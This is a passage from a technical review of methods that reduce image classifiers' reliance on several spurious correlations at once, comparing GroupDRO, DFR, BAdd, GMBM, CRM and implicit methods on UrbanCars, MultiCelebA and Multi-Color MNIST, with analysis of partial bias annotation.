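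A method can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. Subsampling had a joint gap of only 6.3 points, but its accuracy was 64.8% on images that conflicted with both biases, ten points lower than GroupDRO's. It keeps ten images from each of the eight groups, or 80 of the 8,000 training images, and its accuracy was low on every kind of image.

All four methods also lost in-distribution accuracy. Domain-independent training and DFR each lost between 8 and 9 points, and GroupDRO lost 6. Part of this loss is unavoidable because background and object are useful cues on data that resemble the training set, and a network that ignores them has less information.

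### MultiCelebA and Multi-Color MNIST

UrbanCars consists of pasted images. In *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) made a benchmark, MultiCelebA, from real portraits in CelebA. The task is to tell whether a person has high cheekbones. One version has gender and age as the biases, and the other adds whether the mouth is slightly open. The researchers chose these attributes after an analysis showed that each correlated strongly with high cheekbones.

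They then removed images from the training set until gender and age each agreed with the class in 95.3% of the images. In the version with two biases, 0.22% of the training images conflict with both, close to the 0.25% in UrbanCars.

They also used Multi-Color MNIST, an earlier synthetic data set in which each digit has two usual colours, one on the left and one on the right. It has ten classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time, compared with 50% for the other two data sets.

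The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on images that conflict with both biases. All methods except standard training had annotations for both.

| Method | UrbanCars | MultiCelebA | Multi-Color MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 28.4 | 19.0 | 20.8 |
| Upsampling | 76.0 | 75.6 | 42.0 |
| Upweighting | 80.0 | 78.7 | 37.1 |
| GroupDRO | 75.2 | 74.6 | 52.3 |
| Subsampling | 64.8 | 78.0 | – |
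| LISA | 80.8 | 77.6 | – |
| DFR | 44.5 | 28.5 | – |

Upsampling draws images from rare groups more often instead of giving them a larger weight. LISA trains on blends of two images, such as two from the same class with different bias values.

On UrbanCars and MultiCelebA, most of these methods raised accuracy from far below chance to about 75–80%. GroupDRO did no better than simple upweighting on either data set. On Multi-Color MNIST, GroupDRO was the best of the three methods tested, but it still misclassified nearly half of the images.

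MultiCelebA also shows how unevenly a network can rely on two biases of equal strength in the data:

| Method | Both agree | Only age conflicts | Only gender conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.2 | 89.2 | 58.2 | 19.0 |
| Upweighting | 79.0 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| GroupDRO | 81.2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 74.6 |
| DFR | 91.3 | 83.6 | 46.7 | 28.5 |

With standard training, an unusual gender reduced accuracy by 40 points and an unusual age by only 9. Upweighting removed nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the four combinations of usual and unusual gender and age, but it lowered accuracy by 19 points on images where both were usual. GroupDRO's remaining errors were more common when gender was unusual, so the model probably still relied somewhat on gender.

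DFR worsened results when only gender conflicted. Kim and colleagues suggest that standard training does not produce good enough features when there are several biases. Another possible reason is that they used the version of DFR that fits the new last layer to training images, which Kirichenko and colleagues had found less effective than fitting it to held-out images. Only 0.22% of the images were in the rarest category, so the network may well have memorised most of that category before DFR began.

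### Grouping images by what they conflict with

Kim and colleagues divide the data differently. They pool images from all classes and group them only by whether they agree or conflict with each bias. With D biases this gives 2^D groups, however many classes or bias values there are. UrbanCars has four such groups instead of eight. Biased MNIST would have 2⁷ = 128 instead of 10⁸, and with 50,000 training images, even the group that conflicts with all seven biases would have about 11 images. Kim and colleagues did not test their method on Biased MNIST, so it is unclear whether 11 would be enough.

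Each group contains every class, so the network can learn the full task within each group. A shortcut helps in some groups and hurts in others. The method uses multi-objective optimisation, which tries to lower several losses together, to look for updates that reduce this conflict.

Suppose a network has two adjustable numbers, its reliance on the background and its reliance on the car. For images with the usual background, the gradient of the loss might be (−1, −1), so increasing either number would lower the loss. For images with an unusual background, it might be (3, −1), so relying on the background raises the loss and relying on the car lowers it. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give

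0.75 × (−1, −1) + 0.25 × (3, −1) = (0, −1).

These weights give the shortest combined gradient of any weights that add up to 1. A training step using this gradient makes the model rely more on the car and leaves its reliance on the background unchanged.

In the full method, the network minimises the weighted loss Σ_g w_g L_g(θ), where w_g is the weight of group g. Every ten steps or so, the method also adjusts the weights to lower

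Σ_g w_g L_g(θ) + λ ‖Σ_g w_g ∇L_g(θ)‖².

The second term pushes the weights toward values that make the groups' gradients cancel where they conflict. The multiplier λ starts at zero and grows during training as long as the combined gradient is not zero.

The first term is more surprising because it moves weight towards groups with a low loss, the opposite of what GroupDRO does. Kim and colleagues argue that the rarest group has the lowest training loss because the network memorises it, so this term increases that group's weight. But their ablation suggests the term contributes little. On MultiCelebA, fixed equal weights gave an unbiased accuracy of 79.2%, the first term alone gave 77.3%, the second alone gave 82.3%, and both together gave 82.9%.

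The new groups do not help every method. With them, GroupDRO's unbiased accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 78.8%, and subsampling's fell from 77.7% to 73.3%. The new optimisation reached 79.2% with the old groups, so most of the improvement came from combining the two changes.

The complete method correctly classified 82.6% of the MultiCelebA images and 87.6% of the UrbanCars images that conflicted with both biases, about 4 and 7 points more than the best methods in the earlier comparison table. On Multi-Color MNIST it reached 48.1%, four points below GroupDRO, although its unbiased accuracy was slightly higher (80.0% against 78.7%). On UrbanCars, domain-independent training had already reached 89.4% in Li and colleagues' experiments, but with lower in-distribution accuracy.

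### Adding the biases during training

Another repair needs no groups at all. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, in *BAdd*, give the network the bias information during training so that it has no reason to learn it from the image. If h is the network's own representation of an image and b₁, b₂ and so on are features that encode its bias variables, the last layer receives

h + b₁ + b₂ + … + b_M.

The added features can come from the annotations or from separate networks that predict each bias variable. After training, the method drops these features and retrains only the last layer, using h alone.

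Sarridis and colleagues added these features to break a cycle they observed in standard training. When a batch contains some bias-conflicting images, the network learns to rely less on the bias. This raises the loss on the many bias-aligned images in the next batches, so the network returns to relying on the bias. With the added features, the loss on aligned images stays low however h changes.

An idealised version of UrbanCars shows why this can remove the incentive to learn a shortcut. Suppose the added background and object features each contribute ±ln 19 to the score for the correct class, which matches their 95% reliability, and h contributes nothing yet. The size of each image's gradient is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. For one class of 4,000 images:

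| Background | Object | Images | Gradient per image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usual | usual | 3,610 | 0.003 | 10 |
| unusual | usual | 190 | 0.5 | 95 |
| usual | unusual | 190 | 0.5 | 95 |
| unusual | unusual | 10 | 0.997 | 10 |

Images with the usual background push h towards recognising the background with a total strength of 105, and those with an unusual background push the other way with the same strength, so the background has no net effect. Neither does the object. All 210 units push h towards recognising the car, because the car matches the class in every row. Without the added features, every image would start with a gradient of 0.5, and the push towards recognising the background would be 1,900, with only 100 in the other direction.

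The number of added features grows only in proportion to the number of biases. Biased MNIST would need 70 features, one for each bias value, although those values can form 10⁷ combinations. But the balance in this example depends on the biases having additive effects. If two biases interacted, a sum of separate features might leave some incentive to learn their combination.

On UrbanCars, BAdd had 91.0% in-distribution accuracy, with a background gap of 4.3 points, an object gap of 1.6 and a joint gap of 3.9. Its accuracy on images that conflict with both biases was therefore about 87%, almost the same as that of the method from Kim and colleagues.

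Sarridis and colleagues also created FB-Biased-MNIST, in which each digit has a usual foreground colour and a usual background colour. When each colour was the digit's usual one 99% of the time, accuracy was 25.5% with standard training, 42.0% with the best earlier method they tested, and 69.5% with BAdd. The gains were smaller on unaltered CelebA, where the task was to recognise gender and the biases were lipstick and heavy make-up. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 92.7% on images that conflicted with the make-up bias, and from 91.1% to 95.1% on images that conflicted with the lipstick bias.

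### Suppressing what remains

BAdd retrains the last layer after removing the added features, but it does not check whether h still contains some of the bias. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, add a step for this. Their method, GMBM, has two stages:

1. Train a separate encoder for each annotated bias, and add the encoders' features to h. Biases whose features are more similar to h for a given image get more weight, and the weights add up to 1.
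2. Stop adding those features and fine-tune the network on h alone, with a penalty on its sensitivity to the directions that encode the biases.

For the penalty, GMBM first removes from each bias feature b_j the part that points in the same direction as h:

l_j = b_j − (h·b_j / ‖h‖²) h.

It then adds 0.01 × Σ_j (∇_h L · l_j)² to the loss L. The expression in brackets measures how quickly the loss changes as h moves in the direction l_j. If moving h along the background direction changes the loss, the network is still sensitive to the background, and the penalty is positive. Removing the part parallel to h is meant to protect useful information that overlaps with a bias.

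On FB-Biased-MNIST with 99% correlations, GMBM reached 74.6% accuracy, five points more than BAdd. With 90% correlations, the difference was half a point. Dwivedi and colleagues also tested gender classification on COCO photographs, with sports equipment and kitchen objects as biases. On images that conflicted with the sports bias, GMBM's accuracy was 83.9% and BAdd's was 77.8%, but the two methods were almost equal on the kitchen bias.

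The CelebA comparison by Dwivedi and colleagues is harder to interpret. GMBM beat BAdd by 1.5 points on images that conflicted with the lipstick bias and by one point on images that conflicted with the make-up bias. But they tested on a 30% split of the data, where BAdd scored about two points less than in its original paper. GMBM's scores are slightly below BAdd's original ones, so the ranking may depend on the test images.

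Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that GMBM needs annotations for every bias it is meant to remove, and that it has difficulty with biases that are almost inseparable from the class, such as make-up when the task is to recognise gender. All of their experiments used just two bias variables, as did the experiments with several biases in *BAdd*, so neither paper shows how well its method would work with seven.

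### Extrapolating to combinations that never occur

A combination of attributes that is missing from the training data has no examples to reweight. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case. It assumes that each attribute of an image, including its class, has its own energy term, and that the energy of a combination is the sum of these terms. A low energy means the image fits the combination well.

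Their method, CRM, first trains a classifier to predict all the attributes together. It then adjusts the classifier for the combinations expected at test time, including those absent from the training data. With UrbanCars, the classifier would predict the car, the background and the object, even though the task is only to classify the car.

The additive assumption makes it possible to work out the energy of a missing combination from others. Suppose the training data had no urban cars with both a country background and a country object. For an image considered as an urban car, write E for its energy. Then

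E(country, country) = E(country, urban) + E(urban, country) − E(urban, urban).

The car term appears once on the left and a net of once on the right (1 + 1 − 1 = 1), and each background and object term also balances. The three combinations on the right all occur in the training data, so a model that has learned their energies can calculate the fourth. This sum is an affine combination because its coefficients add up to 1. Mahajan and colleagues prove that CRM can extrapolate to combinations within particular affine hulls, which are the sets of combinations that can be built this way from observed ones.

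This could greatly reduce the number of combinations a data set must contain. Biased MNIST has eight attributes, including the digit, each with ten values. If additive energies described it exactly, 1 + 8 × 9 = 73 suitably chosen combinations would in principle be enough to determine all 10⁸, and the training set contains thousands of combinations.

The assumption is weakest where attributes change each other's appearance. For example, a digit the same colour as its background would be invisible, which no sum of separate terms for the two colours would predict. A cow that partly hides a car would cause a similar problem.

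## What happens when only some of the biases are annotated?

An explicit method with annotations for one of two biases usually reduces the model's errors on images that conflict with that bias, but it can increase errors on images that conflict with the other. Accuracy on images that conflict with both still tends to rise, sometimes only slightly. Alavi's linear model, from November 2026, accounts for both effects. It also suggests that whether partial annotation is enough depends mainly on how well the network recognises the intended feature.

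### UrbanCars with one annotation

Li and colleagues also trained the four explicit methods on UrbanCars with annotations for only the background or only the object. They used the same annotations to decide when to stop training. The gaps are in percentage points, and the last column can be calculated from the other figures.

| Annotated | Method | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Unbiased accuracy (%) |
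|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Standard training | 97.8 | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 | 75 |
| Background | GroupDRO | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 | 75 |
| Background | Domain-independent training | 94.7 | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 | 83 |
| Background | Subsampling | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 | 75 |
| Background | DFR | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 | 77 |
| Object | Standard training | 97.6 | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 | 74 |
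| Object | GroupDRO | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 | 74 |
| Object | Domain-independent training | 94.2 | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 | 77 |
| Object | Subsampling | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 | 64 |
| Object | DFR | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 | 75 |

In all eight debiasing runs, the gap for the annotated bias shrank and the gap for the other bias grew. GroupDRO's object gap grew from 11.3 to 26.9 points when the background was annotated, and subsampling's background gap grew from 15.4 to 60.2 points when the object was annotated. DFR had the smallest increases, at 2.3 and 3.7 points. These could be due to chance, since the gaps under standard training vary by more than that between studies. Its background gap was only 8.3 points when Alavi rebuilt the data set.

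The joint gap shrank in every run, but partly because in-distribution accuracy fell, so the smaller gap somewhat overstates the benefit. When the object was annotated, subsampling reduced the joint gap by 6.4 points, but accuracy on images that conflicted with both biases rose only from 28.8% to 30.7%.

The methods look worse when measured by unbiased accuracy. GroupDRO left it about the same whichever bias was annotated, which means the method mostly moved errors from one kind of image to another. Subsampling lowered it by ten points when the object was annotated. Only domain-independent training with the background annotated improved it by much.

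A developer who had annotated only the object would probably not notice the problem if the test images had the same correlations as the training images. After subsampling, accuracy on images with an unusual object would rise from about 84% to 92%, which would still be lower than accuracy on images with a usual object. Accuracy on images where only the background is unusual would fall from 82% to 33%, but these images make up less than 5% of the data, and no annotation would identify them.

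The experiment may understate the effect in practice. The UrbanCars validation set is balanced, so half the images in each annotated group conflict with the unannotated bias. Using this set to decide when to stop training therefore still took some account of that bias. Most developers would have validation images as skewed as their training images.

### Salience, margin and the additive rule

Alavi's linear model weights each cue's vote by the logarithm of the odds that the cue is right. Alavi calls this weight the cue's salience and the intended feature the core. Logistic regression with unlimited data learns exactly these weights if the cues are independent within each class, because the log-odds from independent cues add up.

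Covering a shortcut means randomising it in every training example, so that it agrees with the class half the time and its salience is ln 1 = 0. The theory describes edits to the examples, but balancing groups has the same effect on the correlations. If the usual and unusual backgrounds in UrbanCars have equal total weight in each class, the background's salience drops to zero. The object still agrees with the class 95% of the time, so its salience stays at 2.94.

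The rule for when the classifier is right now counts only the uncovered shortcuts. If a set F of shortcuts conflicts with the class in some group of images, the margin of that group is

M = s_core + (saliences of uncovered shortcuts that agree) − (saliences of uncovered shortcuts in F).

As before, if the core points to the right class, the classifier is right on the group exactly when M is above zero.

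Covering one more shortcut, with salience s_j, therefore has opposite effects on different groups:

- If the shortcut conflicts with the class in a group, the group's margin rises by s_j.
- If it agrees with the class, the group's margin falls by s_j, because the shortcut was helping. The classifier goes from right to wrong if the old margin was above zero but no larger than s_j.

The worst group is the one where every uncovered shortcut conflicts. Its margin is s_core minus the sum of the saliences of the uncovered shortcuts. Covering another shortcut removes one term from that sum, so the worst margin always rises and worst-group accuracy cannot fall.

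### An example with two shortcuts

Suppose the core has a salience of 1.0 and the two shortcuts have saliences of 1.5 and 1.2. These correspond to cues that agree with the class in about 73%, 82% and 77% of training examples. The margins are:

| Covered | Neither conflicts | Only the first conflicts | Only the second conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 | −1.7 |
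| The second | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| The first | 2.2 | 2.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When only the first shortcut conflicts, the margin is 1.0 − 1.5 + 1.2 = 0.7, so the classifier is right. Once the second shortcut is covered, its 1.2 is removed and the margin falls to 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the classifier is wrong. The worst margin still rises from −1.7 to −0.5.

A rising margin does not necessarily mean higher accuracy. Here the classifier remains wrong on the worst group until both shortcuts are covered. With no coverage it is right on three of the four groups, and with either shortcut covered it is right on only two. Unbiased accuracy would therefore fall from 75% to 50% before rising to 100%. (These figures again assume that the core points to the right class.)

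The rule also implies that once a method has completely removed the background's influence, images with only an unusual object should be as hard as images where both the object and the background are unusual. The UrbanCars results can test this. The accuracies below come from the gaps Li and colleagues reported. "Other bias only" means the bias without annotations.

| Annotated | Method | Other bias only conflicts (%) | Both conflict (%) |
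|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Standard training | 86.5 | 29.3 |
| Background | Domain-independent training | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| Background | Subsampling | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Background | GroupDRO | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Object | Standard training | 82.2 | 28.8 |
| Object | Domain-independent training | 58.1 | 58.4 |
| Object | Subsampling | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| Object | GroupDRO | 64.3 | 40.8 |

For domain-independent training and subsampling, the two accuracies are within about two points of each other, as the rule predicts. The same change therefore widens one gap and narrows the other.

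GroupDRO only partly removed the annotated bias. With the object annotated, its object gap was 0.5 points, but an unusual object still lowered accuracy by more than 23 points when the background was also unusual. A network can have a small gap for one bias and still rely on it, because the gap is measured on images where the other bias agrees with the class and can compensate.

### When partial coverage is enough

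The classifier is right on every group exactly when

s_core > sum of the uncovered saliences.

Not every shortcut therefore has to be covered, as long as the core is more salient than whatever remains. The smallest sufficient set is found by covering the most salient shortcuts first. If the core in the example had a salience of 1.3 instead of 1.0, covering only the first shortcut would be enough, because 1.2 would remain. Covering only the second would leave 1.5, which is too much.

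In UrbanCars, annotating one bias leaves the other with log-odds of 2.94, so the car's shape would have to identify the class more than 95% of the time to outweigh it. A network given domain-independent training with both annotations correctly classified about 89% of images of every kind. This suggests that, at least in that network, the car alone was too weak a cue for one annotation to be enough.

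Unequal class sizes raise the requirement because a classifier also favours the larger class. This reduces the margin for the smaller class by |ln(π / (1 − π))|, where π is the smaller class's share of the data. The reduction is about 1.3 for a class that makes up 21% of the images.

The order of annotation can matter too. In UrbanCars, standard training had a larger gap for the background than for the object, so following the rule would mean annotating the background first. Domain-independent training had a higher minimum accuracy with the background annotated (67.7%) than with the object annotated (58.1%), but the choice made little difference for GroupDRO. Choosing the order also requires a measure of salience, which is difficult to obtain for a bias without annotations.

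### Tests in simulations

Alavi first fitted logistic regression to simulated data with three or five shortcuts of varying strength. With 100,000 training examples, the rule did not match the fitted classifier in 0.39% of 7,680 checks, and all of these mismatches were on groups with margins close to zero. With 1,000 examples, the mismatch rate was 3.8%.

In one simulation, the core feature matched the class 80% of the time, and three shortcuts matched it 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. When only the first shortcut was covered, the classifier failed in all ten runs on examples where only the second conflicted with the class. Covering the first two made it right on every group. The third could stay uncovered because its salience was 0.41, lower than the core feature's 1.39.

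A second test used 200 random combinations of three shortcuts. Among the 9,600 cases where the newly covered shortcut agreed with the class, the rule predicted that the classifier would go from right to wrong in 813, or about 8%. The classifier did so in 98.4% of those cases. Such reversals are predictable, but they are not the usual result of covering a shortcut.

When Alavi randomised the shortcut in only half of the training examples, just 34.6% of the predicted failures occurred. The covered shortcuts kept some weight, so they could still help when they agreed. On UrbanCars, DFR removed only part of the annotated bias, so most of the support from that bias remained, which may explain why DFR did so little harm there.

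### Tests on cats and dogs

Alavi next used the images of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts, and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with five random seeds for each of the 16 possible sets of covered shortcuts. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Worst-group accuracy is averaged over all sets of the same size, and the other columns show the range across those sets.

| Shortcuts covered | Worst-group accuracy | Unbiased accuracy | In-distribution accuracy |
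|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 51.1 | 99.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 50.3–52.3 | 97.6–99.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 51.7–54.4 | 95.2–96.4 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 50.0–55.8 | 84.5–96.1 |
| 4 | 70.9 | 72.4 | 73.0 |

Annotating three of the four shortcuts barely helped. The animals were hard for this network to recognise, and each shortcut was a stronger cue than the animal itself. By the rule, all four shortcuts therefore had to be annotated for the network to classify every group correctly. Only one partial set helped noticeably. It left out the colour tint, one of the weaker shortcuts, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 22.1%.

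The worst group's average margin rose every time Alavi covered another shortcut. Its accuracy fell in two of the 32 comparisons, by less than one point each, and was already close to zero in both.

Accuracy changed much more in individual groups. It fell by 32.7 points on average in groups where the newly covered shortcut agreed with the class but another, uncovered shortcut conflicted with it, and rose by 28.1 points where the newly covered shortcut conflicted with the class. Across all groups, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes were in the predicted direction.

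Covering a shortcut that agrees lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average even when all the conflicting shortcuts were already covered, which contradicts one of the predictions, that it would make no difference. Most of the loss came when the last shortcut was covered. Many of the animals were hard to recognise, and the network had been getting those images right only because of the shortcut. The simple version of the rule does not predict this loss because it assumes that the core always indicates the right class.

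Alavi then added four more shortcuts and covered only the original four, to see whether the benefit would carry over to the new ones. Training the network to ignore the original shortcuts did not teach it to ignore similar new ones, and average accuracy on images where only new shortcuts conflicted fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Of the 15 groups of this kind, 11 got significantly worse and none improved. In each of the other four groups, only one new shortcut conflicted, and the remaining three new shortcuts could still outweigh it.

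### Tests on photographs of birds

The results were much better when the network could recognise the intended feature well. Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land and water scenes and added a semi-transparent watermark to some of them. The background agreed with the class 95% of the time and the watermark 90% of the time. A ResNet-50 that had already been trained on ImageNet reached these accuracies, in per cent:

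| Covered | Neither conflicts | Only background conflicts | Only watermark conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.6 | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | 99.3 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Watermark | 99.2 | 86.2 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 |

Covering the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on images where only the watermark conflicted, and covering the watermark lowered it by 5.7 points on images where only the background conflicted. But covering the background alone raised accuracy on the hardest images by 27 points and unbiased accuracy from about 89% to 96%, so partial coverage was clearly worthwhile here. The accuracies in the last column nearly match those for the uncovered bias alone, as they did in UrbanCars.

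Alavi found the same directions of change with an image encoder from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. The side effects were larger when only the last layer was trained. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 84.2% on images where only the background conflicted.

The rule did not predict the size of these changes. On average, swapping the bird changed the ResNet-50's output by 9.3 units, swapping the background changed it by 4.4, and adding or removing the watermark changed it by 2.6. Since 9.3 is more than 4.4 + 2.6, the rule implies that the network should have classified all four groups correctly from the start. Its errors came from photographs where the bird had less influence than average. The average saliences therefore predict the direction of a change better than the number of images it affects.

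### Does reliance on the other bias increase?

Li and colleagues describe the wider gaps as amplified reliance on the unannotated bias, but in the linear model that reliance does not increase. Covering the background leaves the object's weight at 2.94, and accuracy falls only because the background no longer helps when the object points to the wrong class.

A second version of the model applies to training data in which every cue always agrees with the class. Gradient descent then approaches the separating line with the widest margin, and a cue's salience is the square of its size. In one simulation of this version, covering the first of three shortcuts raised the second's share of the total weight from 0.467 to 0.548. But the core's share rose by the same factor, so the network did not rely more on the second shortcut relative to the core.

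The measurements on the bird photographs are consistent with this. After Alavi covered the watermark, the effect of swapping the background rose from 4.4 to 5.0, but the effect of swapping the bird also rose, from 9.3 to 11.2. The comparison is rough because the scale of the outputs varies between training runs.

However, loss of support does not seem to explain the whole result for subsampling. Accuracy on images that conflict with both biases should improve substantially once the object no longer misleads the network, yet it rose by only two points. This is probably because subsampling discards so many images. Balancing UrbanCars by object keeps 800 of the 8,000 training images and reduces the number with an unusual background from 400 to about 40. The network then has much less data from which to learn what the cars look like, and so few images that discourage it from using the background.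 With subsampling, it may really have relied more on the background, relative to the car.

### Where the model may not apply

The theory assumes that the method removes the covered bias completely, which methods that rely on annotations often cannot do. On the cat and dog images, covering all four shortcuts by editing gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%. GroupDRO with all four shortcuts annotated averaged 34.4%, with results ranging from 0.8% to 50.1% across seeds. Editing can create combinations missing from the training data, while GroupDRO can only reweight existing images.

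The theory also assumes that the biases are independent within each class. Biases in natural data often overlap, so balancing one can partly balance another and make partial annotation more useful. When Sagawa and colleagues gave GroupDRO annotations for lipstick instead of gender, it still corrected much of the gender bias. UrbanCars excludes such overlap by design, so it may be a harder test of partial annotation than many real data sets.

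### MultiCelebA with two of three biases annotated

Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on real portraits. They trained models to recognise high cheekbones with gender and age annotated, but without annotations for whether the mouth was slightly open. They then tested the models on all three biases. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Method | Gender and age conflict | All three conflict | Unbiased accuracy, three biases |
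|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 19.0 | 11.1 | 63.8 |
| DFR | 28.5 | 26.2 | 61.3 |
| GroupDRO | 74.6 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| Upweighting | 78.7 | 63.4 | 75.8 |
| Subsampling | 78.0 | 65.8 | 72.6 |
| Multi-objective training | 82.6 | 70.0 | 78.4 |

On images that conflicted with all three biases, accuracy rose from 11.1% with standard training to 61.4% with GroupDRO and 70.0% with multi-objective training. Unbiased accuracy also rose, by about 10 and 15 points respectively. These gains are much larger than GroupDRO's on UrbanCars with one annotation. Learning from Failure, which used no bias annotations, reached 60.1% on the same images, close to GroupDRO.

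The result was probably better in part because the unannotated bias was the weakest. Kim and colleagues removed images to strengthen the correlations with gender and age, but not with the mouth. In the training set, 0.22% of images conflict with gender and age, and 0.07% conflict with all three biases, so the mouth agrees with the class in only about two-thirds of the images that conflict with the other two. If that holds for the rest of the data, the mouth's salience is roughly 0.8, compared with 3.0 for each of the others. Annotating gender and age would then remove the two strongest shortcuts, in line with the rule for partial coverage.

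Kim and colleagues did not report separate results for images where only the mouth conflicted, so the test does not show whether correcting for gender and age made the models worse on those images. When the mouth conflicted in addition to the other attributes, GroupDRO scored 13 points lower and standard training 8 points lower, but standard training scored only 19 points without the mouth conflict, which limited how far it could drop.

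## Where do implicit methods underperform when there are several biases?

Implicit methods perform worst when a network learns one bias sooner than another or relies on it more. The reference model then mainly reveals that bias, so the method corrects it and leaves the other in place. On images that conflict with two biases, results range from worse than guessing to within about three points of GroupDRO, depending on the method and the data. Newer methods designed for several biases have done well on synthetic digits, but there is little evidence that they help on photographs with more than one bias.

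### UrbanCars without annotations

Li and colleagues trained five implicit methods on UrbanCars without bias annotations in the training set. JTT and EIIL each appear twice, once with a reference model trained for one epoch and once with a reference model trained for two. The gaps are in percentage points, and the last column is calculated from the in-distribution accuracy and the joint gap.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Accuracy when both conflict (%) |
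|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 | 28.4 |
| LfF | 97.2 | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 | 34.0 |
| JTT, one epoch | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 | 55.8 |
| JTT, two epochs | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 | 42.5 |
| EIIL, one epoch | 95.5 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 | 50.6 |
| EIIL, two epochs | 95.5 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 | 45.9 |
| DebiAN | 98.0 | −14.9 | −10.5 | −69.0 | 29.0 |
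| Spectral decoupling | 97.3 | −15.0 | −3.6 | −36.1 | 61.2 |

LfF, JTT and EIIL each narrowed the gap for one bias and widened it for the other, although JTT's two-point increase in the object gap could be due to chance. DebiAN had almost no effect. Most of the methods improved accuracy on images that conflict with both biases, but the best of them was 14 points below the 75.2% that GroupDRO reached using annotations for both biases. The figures probably overstate what these methods can do without annotations, because Li and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to decide when to stop training, and computing that accuracy requires labels for both biases.

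EIIL with a one-epoch reference model had nearly the same single-bias gaps as GroupDRO with only the background annotated (4.2 and 26.9 points). EIIL's inferred environments therefore seem to have worked much like background annotations, with the same side effect on the object.

Spectral decoupling, which doesn't try to identify conflicting images, did better. It left the background gap unchanged but cut the object gap by two-thirds and the joint gap by almost half. Its unbiased accuracy, calculated from the gaps, is about 84%, the same as GroupDRO's with both annotations, and it lost almost no in-distribution accuracy. But CutMix, another general-purpose technique, which pastes a patch of one training image over another, tripled the background gap to 45 points and left the network with only 10% accuracy when both biases conflicted.

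### Biases that a network learns at different times

To find the cause, Li and colleagues tracked a network's predictions during standard training. The network labels every image "urban" or "country", and they compared these labels with the background and the object as well as with the car. On the balanced validation set, a network that ignored the background would match it 50% of the time. After one epoch, the predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%.

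Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse the speed of learning in a simplified model of very wide networks. At the start of training, the influence of a bias grows at the rate

β_s(2α − 1) / 2,

where β_s is the strength of the misleading feature and α is the share of training images in which it agrees with the class. The influence of the intended feature grows at the rate β_c / 2, where β_c is its own strength. In UrbanCars, α is 0.95 for both biases, so by this formula the background can only be learned faster if it is the stronger feature. This seems plausible, because it fills most of the picture.

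Suppose a reference model classifies entirely by background. For one class of UrbanCars, JTT's error set would then be the 200 images with an unusual background. Of these, 190 (95%) have the usual object, the same share as in the rest of the class. Giving these images extra weight therefore has the same effect as annotating only the background.

LfF has the same problem. It gives a low weight to an image with a usual background and an unusual object, because a network that relies on the background classifies it easily. Yet such images could teach the second network not to rely on the object.

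Training the reference model for two epochs instead of one reversed which bias JTT and EIIL corrected. Both methods now narrowed the object gap and widened the background gap. Li and colleagues explain this by the network's growing reliance on the object, which made the object easier to infer. But after two epochs the network's predictions matched the two biases about equally, so we might have expected a more even correction. A developer without bias annotations could not tell which stopping point was better.

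### Multi-Color MNIST: one colour replaces the other

Implicit methods fail most clearly on Multi-Color MNIST, where each digit usually appears with one colour on the left and another on the right. Kim and colleagues compiled the accuracies below, in per cent. PGI is another method that infers groups without annotations, while GroupDRO used annotations for both colours.

| Method | Neither conflicts | Only left conflicts | Only right conflicts | Both conflict | Unbiased accuracy |
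|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100.0 | 79.5 | 96.5 | 20.8 | 74.2 |
| LfF | 99.6 | 98.6 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 52.0 |
| EIIL | 100.0 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 10.9 | 69.7 |
| PGI | 98.6 | 26.6 | 82.6 | 9.5 | 54.3 |
| DebiAN | 100.0 | 76.5 | 95.6 | 16.0 | 72.0 |
| GroupDRO | 98.0 | 77.3 | 87.2 | 52.3 | 78.7 |

With LfF, an unusual left colour changed accuracy by at most one point, while an unusual right colour lowered it by about 94 points. The final network had stopped using the left colour and classified almost entirely by the right one.

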